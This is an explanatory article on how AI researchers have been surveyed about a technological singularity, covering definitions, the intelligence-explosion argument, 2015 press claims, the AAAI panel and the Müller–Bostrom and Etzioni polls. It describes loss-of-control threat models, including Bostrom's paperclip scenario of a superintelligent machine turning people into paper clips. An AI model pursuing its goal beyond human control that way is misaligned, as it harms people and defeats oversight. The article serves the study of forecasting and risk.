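# Do AI researchers expect a technological singularity? The survey evidence

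## What a technological singularity is and how a survey can ask about it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually attributed to machines smarter than humans, becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Since the early 2010s, several groups have polled artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about the idea or parts of it. The results have supported headlines saying that researchers expect a singularity and headlines saying that they don't, partly because the term covers several predictions and the groups polled different people.

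Three writers gave the idea of a technological singularity its present form. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's wording only implies the loop, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than its maker. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building one early. He wrote that the first one would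 be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Progress would then accelerate into a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and the human era would end. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word "singularity" when he paraphrased a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. Vinge believed that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He described four routes to it: intelligent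 computers, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, very close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. AI researchers mainly study the first, so even if they all answered "no", much of his argument would be unaffected.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the term in yet another sense in his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*. His singularity is a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and multiply their intelligence millions of times. He expects it around 2045, the date he first gave in 2005. He expects human-level AI much earlier, and predicts that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse in text indistinguishably from a person. Someone who shares his date for human-level AI may therefore still expect the singularity sixteen years later, or never.

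Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity rests on growth in computer hardware. AI Impacts, a think tank that also surveys AI researchers, reconstructs the argument of his earlier book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 computations per second. He projected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10^17 computations per second and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so one year's new machines would match the whole of humanity. He did not count that as the singularity, which he placed in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars alone would buy 10^26 computations per second and a year's new hardware would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. AI Impacts could not see why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion. The arithmetic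 is also weak because a billionfold gain in about fifteen years requires computing per dollar to double every six months, whereas Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months.

### Words that researchers use in different senses

Mathematicians had the word "singularity" before futurists did, and the mathematical sense is much stricter. Ord writes A for the capability of an AI system and lets its growth depend on its present level:

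dA/dt = k·A^r

If r equals 1, capability grows exponentially and each doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to a finite total, and capability becomes infinite at a definite date. The equation has a singularity only in this last case. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity; proponents mean that such a curve might fit for a while, until some limit stops the growth. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, for instance when dA/dt equals A·log(A). Kurzweil calls his use of the word "singularity" a metaphor. So a researcher could expect the fastest technical progress in history and still truthfully deny that a mathematical singularity is coming.

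Superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans in practically every field. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI with little human help. An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration that would follow if this loop took hold. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the end state.

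Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that they used "singularity", "takeoff", "recursive improvement" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way. Careful authors also define these terms differently. Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By that standard it has already begun, since AI companies now use AI to write much of their code.

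The term "intelligence explosion" also has more than one definition. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that it meant AI developing better AI, each round faster than the last, until the process sustains itself without human intervention. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A researcher who expects AI to compress years of progress into months while people still direct the work would expect an intelligence explosion under the second definition but not the first. If a survey doesn't define the term, each respondent has to decide what it means.

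### Four predictions in one word

For the purposes of a poll, it helps to break the singularity into four predictions and ask about each on its own:

- Machines reach human level. Surveys usually call this AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks) or HLMI (high-level machine intelligence, which in the AI Impacts surveys means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers).
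- Automated research then speeds up further research.
- Superintelligence follows within a few years.
- The result is dangerous, or people cannot control it.

A researcher can have good reasons to accept one of these steps and reject the next. For example, human-level machines might not make research much faster. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, list four frictions that could prevent an explosion. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and both may run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Other parts of the work take time; a large training run can last three months or more. A researcher who thinks computing power is already the bottleneck can expect human-level machines and still doubt that millions of them would speed up research much.

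How much the frictions matter is partly an empirical question, but the evidence is thin. The main analysis concerns the returns to research effort, which measure whether software progress expands the automated workforce fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. After full automation, progress accelerates if this value is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If those estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that this finding relies on limited data and simplified assumptions, and they find the evidence on computing power mixed.

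Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because the research is digital and offers many clear measures of success. If so, a respondent could give an early date for the acceleration and a late date for machines that do every human task without contradiction.

An acceleration may run into a limit before it produces superintelligence, and Ord allows for gains that only multiply the speed of progress by some factor. AI could also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general. Whether AI would be dangerous is a separate question, and the three founding writers disagree about it. Vinge thought control was hopeless, while Good made it a condition. Kurzweil expects people to enhance their own minds fast enough to adapt. He predicts that life will change "profoundly for the better" if society meets the challenges,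 but says human survival is in question if it fails. People can also worry about AI without believing in superintelligence, since a much weaker system could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

"Expects a singularity" therefore has no single meaning in a poll. A researcher who gives each of the four predictions a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones come true, gives only about a 13% chance that all four will come true. That researcher would count as a believer in a poll about human-level AI but as a sceptic in one about catastrophe.

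Press reports often blur these distinctions. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* described a 2022 AI Impacts survey of 738 researchers as a poll on a "Singularity-esque scenario", which 33% called likely or quite likely and 47% called unlikely or quite unlikely. The article does not make clear whether the 47% doubted the speed, the superintelligence or something else. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told the magazine that such ideas are hard to study empirically because they lack a consistent definition.

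### Who counts as an AI researcher

No register of full-time AI researchers exists. Every survey draws its invitations from a list of people, called a sampling frame, and each plausible list omits some full-time AI researchers and includes some people who may not qualify.

People who publish at the large machine-learning conferences are easy to find, and their papers are evidence that they do research. But a list of them includes students with one co-authored paper and misses company staff who no longer publish. A scientific society's membership list includes people from older branches of the field and people who mostly teach or manage. Staff at the leading AI companies work most closely with the newest systems, and their careers, and often their money, depend on those systems. Doctoral students may well do more hands-on research than their supervisors, but many readers would not think of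 a student when they hear "AI researcher".

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people they call leading researchers: seven current and four former research scientists at the top AI companies, three professors, one postdoctoral fellow, five PhD students, two scientists at other large technology companies, a startup founder and two people at nonprofits, one of them a forecasting researcher. A narrower definition that excluded the students, the founder and the forecaster would leave 18. The academics in this group were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, so a survey that draws mostly on universities and one that draws mostly on companies could report opposite majorities just because they sampled different people.

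The interviewers found seven of the 25 participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal networks or the recommendations of earlier participants. This is a sensible way to collect informed arguments but a poor way to estimate what a typical researcher believes, since people who write about an intelligence explosion usually think the subject is worth their time.

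### Reading the numbers

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, a rate of about 14%. A low rate leaves room for non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't, but it does not by itself make a result wrong. Someone who finds the singularity silly may delete the invitation, and so may someone at a company who worries about confidentiality. These refusals would push the result in opposite directions, and readers cannot tell from the response rate alone which effect is larger.

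Most surveys about timing report a 50% year, the year by which a respondent gives an event an even chance of having happened. Someone whose 50% year for human-level AI is 2045 thinks it is as likely to arrive after 2045, or never, as it is to arrive by then, so the 50% year is not a prediction of when it will arrive, though it is easily mistaken for one.

A survey can combine many such answers using the mean, which is their sum divided by their number, or the median, which is the middle answer when they are put in order. If five researchers answer 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2045 and the mean is 2056. If the last researcher answers 2500 instead of 2100, the median is still 2045, but the mean rises to 2136, later than any of the other four dates. If that researcher answers "never", the mean can't be calculated, but the median is still 2045. Surveys of AI timelines tend to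 include a few very distant dates, so the median usually represents a typical respondent better. However, it doesn't show how much respondents disagree. The median would also be 2045 if all five researchers had answered 2045.

The last hazard is the framing effect, in which the wording of a question changes people's answers without changing their opinions. A survey might ask, "By what year is there a 50% chance of human-level AI?" or "What is the chance of human-level AI by 2045?" A consistent person who answers 2045 to the first question will answer 50% to the second. Real respondents are often less consistent, and the date in the second question may suggest to them what a reasonable answer is. When two polls from different years use different wording, some of the apparent shift in opinion may come from the wording.

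## Joel Achenbach's 2015 article in the Washington Post

In late December 2015 the Washington Post published "The A.I. Anxiety", a feature by its reporter Joel Achenbach about the fear that intelligent machines might escape human control. Achenbach wrote that most full-time AI researchers, "with a few exceptions", think that "the Bostrom-Tegmark fears are premature". The Week reprinted part of the article with the Post's permission as *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, including that sentence and the interviews around it.

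Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine able to improve itself might destroy humanity. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which was then distributing Elon Musk's money for AI safety research. Achenbach retells Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips becomes superintelligent and turns everything on Earth, including people, into paper clips. Bostrom does not predict this, but he worries more broadly that technology, which put humans in charge of the planet within a couple of centuries, might end up harming them. Tegmark speaks of a race between the power of technology and the wisdom people need to manage it.

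For the opposing view, Achenbach interviewed researchers near Tegmark's office who build AI systems. Daniela Rus, then director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said of the singularity, "It rarely comes up," and added that she didn't think about it. She pointed out that robots beat people at arithmetic and heavy lifting but not at fine movement or abstract thought, and that the self-driving cars of the day needed precise maps and struggled with heavy traffic, rain and snow. Boris Katz, another AI researcher at MIT, thought machines were dangerous because people give them power to act on rules that nobody has thought through. A machine will then sometimes do the wrong thing, "but not because it wants to kill you". Achenbach agrees that this "superstupidity" deserves more attention than superintelligence. His example is the 2010 "flash crash", when the Dow Jones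 index fell by almost 1,000 points within minutes, partly because of automated trading.

### What the sentence rests on

Achenbach gives no source for his claim about most researchers. The excerpt in The Week contains interviews but no survey, head count or list of names. *The AI Anxiety*, a post of 28 December 2015 on the technology news site Slashdot, quotes the line "Rockets can explode", which is missing from the same passage in The Week. The excerpt is therefore incomplete, and the full article could cite a survey that the magazine cut, although a figure supporting the claim would probably have appeared next to it.

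Two interviews are weak evidence about a field. If Achenbach had picked two AI researchers at random, the chance that both would call the fears premature would be 36% if 60% of the field held that view, and 16% if 40% did. Two such answers would therefore be only a little more than twice as likely in the first case as in the second. The two researchers he interviewed worked at the same university, and neither uses the word "premature" in the excerpt. Rus's answer shows how often the subject came up around her, but someone who expected a singularity in 2060 could have given the same answer. Achenbach may have spoken to many people he does not quote.

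He also writes that a "widely repeated observation" compares the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A month earlier, Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, had attributed the comparison to an unnamed "leading researcher". People can repeat a remark because it is funny, so the repetition shows little about how many researchers agreed with it.

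The claim has some independent support. Khatchadourian reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from the technology's nearer benefits and moral problems. Tegmark had written an opinion piece with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which they complained that experts weren't taking the threat seriously. So people on both sides described the field as largely unworried. I would trust Achenbach's sentence as a reporter's impression of the usual attitude among the researchers reporters met in 2015.

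Achenbach's sentence can't be turned into a percentage, because "with a few exceptions" suggests near-unanimity, while "most" needs only a bare majority. It also addresses only the last of the four predictions that make up the idea of a singularity, that the outcome is dangerous or beyond control. The anonymous reader who submitted the story to Slashdot stated the claim more strongly, writing that "actual experts" dismissed the worries as premature, and "not just slightly premature".

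### Three meanings of "premature"

A researcher who is unconcerned by Bostrom's warnings may think that a singularity will never happen, that it won't happen soon, or that nobody needs to worry about it yet.

In *The Singularity* (2009), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that "we'll never see a Singularity" because people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning beyond any machine. Someone who believes this would more naturally call Bostrom's fears baseless than premature.

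Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, described any singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". When asked to clarify, he said that people should still think about even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising, design precautions and set guidelines, as bioethics panels did in the 1970s before genetic engineering was common. He thought there was plenty of time but that some of the work should start.

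Achenbach's wording fits best with the belief that nobody needs to worry yet. The Mars comparison fits it too, since Mars could become overcrowded one day, but people would have to settle there first and would see the problem coming. Bostrom's supporters reject the assumption that there would be enough warning, because a human-level machine that could improve itself very quickly might leave too little time to prepare. Whether the fears are premature therefore depends partly on whether one expects an intelligence explosion and on how long precautions take to develop. A researcher who expects superintelligence in a hundred years could think the worry timely while one who expects it in thirty thinks it premature.

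### Whom "full-time" leaves out

The word "full-time" excludes Bostrom and Tegmark, along with Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, the best-known public worriers of that year. It doesn't exclude Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, who is presumably among the "few exceptions". It is less clear whether it excludes people such as Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor who had worked on machine vision and by 2015 ran a think tank devoted to making intelligent technology beneficial. If it does, some researchers are no longer counted because they became worried, and that by itself makes the remaining group look more sceptical.

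It makes sense to ask people who build AI systems, because they know how the systems fail, as Rus did with self-driving cars. But knowing what a car could not do in 2015 is different from knowing how fast cars would improve. Russell liked to recall that Ernest Rutherford ruled out extracting atomic energy less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. That story is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that something will never happen, but it doesn't show that the thing will happen soon, and AI researchers had often been too optimistic about their own field.

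AI researchers also have a reason to play down dramatic predictions in public, whatever they think in private, because failed promises have led to cuts in research budgets. LeCun complained in 2013 that hype had "killed AI" four times in five decades. Russell reported that senior people who had never voiced concern were privately starting to take the problem seriously, but he was an advocate, and nobody could check his claim.

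### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had already convened a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term effects of AI, including the possible loss of human control. The AAAI lists 25 panel members, all established researchers. They discussed the subject for several months by email and phone, and 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

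The panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, published an interim report that August. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control. One subgroup wanted to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. Panellists nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and work on its different forms.

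This is better evidence than Achenbach's sentence, because the members are known, they spent months on the question, and they considered the explosion and the singularity as well as the danger. But Horvitz and Selman report no vote, probabilities or dates, so "overall" could mean anything from a narrow majority to near-agreement. The members were also leading figures brought together by the AAAI's president, and they may not have thought like the thousands of other researchers.

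The chairs' summary reported scepticism on pace and control, but David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, who chaired the group on that subject, told Fortnow that the singularity could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected easy conversation with computers to come first, followed by an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer improves itself again and again. In November 2009 the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review reported his estimate of a 10% chance of a singularity within 25 years (by 2034) and a 90% chance within 75 years (by 2084). He called it an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

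McAllester put the chance of a singularity in the next 25 years at 10% and still thought the danger worth attention. In a poll that asked only whether a singularity was coming soon, he would have counted as a sceptic. He told Khatchadourian in 2015 that it would feel like hubris to claim 99% certainty of fifty safe years. This is consistent with his own figures, which leave a large chance of a singularity within fifty years.

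*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), a New York Times article about the panel's meeting, could easily have given readers the opposite impression of the panel. It appeared in July, a few weeks before the chairs published their sceptical summary. Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

Opinion may also have changed between the panel and Achenbach's article. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He also described a "change in sentiment among a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed this mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear, thanks largely to neural networks with far more data and computing power. He wrote that more researchers now saw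 human-level AI approaching but had no consensus on what to do about it. This is one man's impression, but he had co-chaired the sceptical panel. If he was right, fewer researchers in 2015 would have said "not soon", though many could still have said "not yet worth worrying about".

### Competing lists in 2015

Achenbach's article came at the end of a year in which several journalists had reported what "real" AI researchers thought. In March, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), published in Fortune, quoted five people offering reassurance. Only three of them worked on AI. The brain theorist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins said, "There won't be an intelligence explosion," at least in the coming decades. Horvitz did not believe that people would lose control of AI, and Michael Littman of Brown University called it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up suddenly and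 turn on people. The economist David Autor discussed jobs and the ethicist Deborah Johnson discussed responsibility for armed drones, but neither said anything about a singularity.

Other reports followed the same pattern. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) claimed that genuine AI researchers did not worry about superintelligence "now or in the future", a much stronger claim than Achenbach's. Markoff's *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (2015) covered a robotics contest for the New York Times, and its headline claimed only that the threat was distant. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Ramez Naam, a technology writer who had worked at Microsoft, quoted a few sceptics, including Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who objected that the popular fear confuses intelligence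 with autonomy.

These accounts draw partly on the same people. Etzioni appears in both Naam's post and Khatchadourian's profile. Etzioni, Horvitz and Andrew Ng, another sceptic whom reporters often quoted, had all sat on the AAAI panel. The panel and the articles are therefore not fully independent confirmations.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Naam's post in May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex article that lists ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good. He included only prestigious people in AI, either full professors with highly cited papers or respected industry scientists, who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk. The list disproved the claim that "no real expert worries", but he chose the names for their opinions, so it can't show what share of the field agreed with them.

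The ten also believed different things:

- Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expected an intelligence explosion within a few decades if trends continued.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s and things to get "really crazy" some time between 2025 and 2040. He said he didn't know about a "singularity".
- Marcus Hutter, a theorist at the Australian National University, thought this century might bring an explosion that deserved the name. He had in mind a simulated society running on ever faster computers, which would speed up without its members necessarily becoming more intelligent.
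- Russell argued from the size of the risks and benefits, and Alexander quotes no date from him.

Alexander thanked people at the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, for their help. Within days the list reappeared as the Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (2015). Tegmark's organisation thus helped compile and distribute the main rebuttal to articles like Achenbach's. Its involvement doesn't make the quotations wrong, but it is relevant to judging how the list came about.

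Alexander did not want a contest between lists. He thought sceptics and believers agreed that human-level AI was not close, that bans on research would be foolish and that a few bright people should start working on the problem. They differed mainly, he thought, over how soon to prepare. LeCun's clarification supports this view, and so does Horvitz, who told National Public Radio that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity and thought even a small chance of such scenarios justified some investment. Hawkins and Fortnow fit his view less well, since Hawkins said there would be no singularity in the coming decades and Fortnow said there would never be one.

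Katja Grace, who surveys researchers for AI Impacts, explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) why such collections of quotations could not settle the matter. She accepted that quotations from many big names show that worry is no longer a fringe view. But readers don't know how many researchers there are in total, how prominent the quoted ones are, or which opinions get into print. Only a poll can supply the total and reduce the bias in which opinions are reported. Alexander cited a poll that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had published in 2014. Achenbach does not mention it in the excerpt, although his key sentence refers to Bostrom.

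## Two early polls with opposite headlines: Müller and Bostrom, and Etzioni

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, their full report on the poll that Alexander cited, Müller and Bostrom (2016) review several smaller, earlier polls. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, published the earliest in 1973. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists had estimated how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom print the answers as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably head counts. If so, 18 people expected such a machine within 20 years, 19 in about 50 years and 25 later still. In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, 123 people voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of human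 intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI estimated when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that passes the Turing test, and their median answer was 2040. At another small conference, in 2011, 35 participants gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. The audience seems to affect the answers more than the year of the poll does. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive.

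### Four groups and one questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom thought the earlier polls too small and too specialised. In 2012 and 2013 they emailed a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups:

- 88 participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most did no technical work, and many distrusted claims of easy progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, gave a keynote there.
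- 111 participants in two Oxford conferences in December 2012, one on AGI and one on its impacts. Müller and Bostrom had hosted the first and organised the second. Most of these people did technical work, and they wanted the field to return to the goal of general intelligence.
- About 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
- The 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

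The table shows each group's replies and median answers. It uses the pollsters' definition of "human-level AI", and the last two columns show the estimated chance of superintelligence within 2 and within 30 years of reaching that level.

| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
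| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom avoided words such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because they thought these would tie the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". This is a much lower bar than the one in the later AI Impacts surveys, where HLMI has to beat human workers at every task.

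The word "most" was unclear. One anonymous respondent in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the pollsters' online collection of replies, pointed out that the target is easier to reach if "scientist" counts as one profession than if it counts as hundreds. The same person asked whether a program built for a single profession would qualify, in which case machines might already have reached the target. Müller and Bostrom concede that it might have been better to explain what they meant by "most".

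Respondents picked the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined 50% year was 2040, but the three groups outside the AGI conferences gave 2048, 2050 and 2050. The AGI attendees pulled the combined figure forward because they supplied 72 of the 170 replies. In 2017, Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the poll had oversampled futurist conferences. He found that the most-cited authors came closest to the mainstream researchers in a larger survey published that year. J. Mark Bishop had raised a similar objection in his reply to the poll. He suspected a bias towards optimism unless the pollsters had drawn on a broad range of engineers working in AI.

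AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited authors. Those are the combined figures, and the original paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070 for this group. The mistake makes the most-cited authors look as optimistic about the 50% year as the AGI attendees.

Even so, the ten-year gap between the two groups is small compared with the disagreement within each. Answers for the 50% year had a standard deviation of 110 years among the most-cited authors and 144 years among the AGI attendees. The form accepted any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raised the means to nearly the same year, 2072 for the most-cited authors and 2073 for the AGI attendees.

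The averages also leave out everyone who ticked "never". This hardly matters at the 50% level, where only seven people did so, but at the 90% level 28 did. Counting them as later than every dated answer moves the median 14 places later in the ranking, so the combined 90% year of 2075 is somewhat too early.

The effect of the missing replies is harder to judge. Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To find out whether other non-respondents shared his doubts, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random from the theory conference and most-cited groups and urged them by personal email to reply. Of the three who did, the two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from the theory conference expected it much later than the median there. Müller and Bostrom found no support in this for the worry that non-respondents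 expected later dates, though they admit that the sample is very small.

Three answers are too few to be reassuring. About half of the 29 most-cited authors who replied put the 50% year at 2050 or earlier. Depending on what the other 71 thought, the share among all hundred could be anywhere from about 15% to about 85%. The invitation may have affected who replied, since it said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and neutral wording in the questions could not correct for that.

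### From human level to superintelligence

The third question is the one that bears on the singularity. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate the chance that, within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

A jump within two years is the closest thing in the poll to an intelligence explosion, and the typical respondent thought it unlikely. The median estimate was 10% overall, 5% among the most-cited authors and 15% among the AGI attendees. The overall mean was higher, at 19%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

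The typical AGI attendee gave superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving within thirty years of HLMI, while the typical most-cited author gave it 50%. The two groups had broadly similar views on when machines would reach human level and differed much more about what would follow. For the AGI attendees, an even chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it give roughly a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2070. For the most-cited authors, an even chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it give roughly 25% by 2080. Both results are slightly too low because they ignore cases in which HLMI arrives later and superintelligence follows quickly. Multiplying group medians is also only a loose guide to what any one person believes.

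Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years. This fairly describes the AGI attendees but overstates the view of the most-cited authors, who as a group put the odds at about even. Human engineers could also reach superintelligence within 30 years by ordinary research, so even a respondent who answered 90% may not have believed in recursive self-improvement.

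Some respondents objected to having to assume HLMI. Tom Ziemke thought that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed HLMI was possible, and that forcing others to assume it would make their answers very difficult to interpret. His concern seems justified. On the first question, about research approaches, nearly 18% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only seven ticked "never" when the next question asked for a 50% year. Unless many of them misread the option, more than twenty people gave a date for something they had just called unattainable, and their answers on superintelligence were guesses about a scenario they didn't expect.

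The last question was about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. On average they gave 52% to the two good outcomes together, 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The two groups recruited for their technical standing were much less worried about catastrophe than the two recruited at conferences. The most-cited authors gave it 8% on average and the Greek researchers 6%, against 24% among the AGI attendees and 18% at the theory conference. Müller and Bostrom knew many people in the conference groups, and some had come to Oxford specifically to discuss the risks.

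### Etzioni's question to the AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, whom journalists had often quoted as a sceptic, did not accept surveys of this kind as evidence for Bostrom's warnings. In September 2016 he published his own poll in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI had sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf that March to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for significant contributions to AI, usually sustained over at least ten years.

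The question opened with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which demands wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity. It then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41%, and their answers fell into four categories:

- In the next 10 years: nobody.
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%, or six people.
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%, or 54 people.
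- Never: 25%, or 20 people.

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that reading, 74 of the 80 fellows thought superintelligence would never come or was too far off to foresee.

The third category is too wide to show how many fellows were unconcerned. It covers every date after early 2041, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, would have chosen it along with someone who expected it in 2500. The AGI conference attendees were the keenest group in the earlier poll, but a typical one would probably have chosen this category too, having given HLMI an even chance by 2040 and superintelligence only a 15% chance within two years of that.

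The question also asked for a date and did not let respondents give a probability. A fellow who believed there was a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have ticked "more than 25 years" and might still have thought it a very serious risk. Among the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median respondent put the chance of HLMI by 2041 below 50%, and the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI at 50%. Multiplying the two gives a rough ceiling of 25% on the chance of superintelligence by 2041.

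Etzioni's remark about the horizon has some merit as a comment on forecasting, since Müller and Bostrom themselves note that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Michie's poll is one exception. Its median answer was 50 years, which is further ahead than in recent polls, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). But 18 of Michie's respondents seem to have expected human-level machines by 1992, and they were wrong. Benjamin Kuipers, who answered the 2012–13 questionnaire, thought "unknown unknowns" mattered most in judging the timing. He compared AI with the mathematician David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had found an unexpected obstacle.

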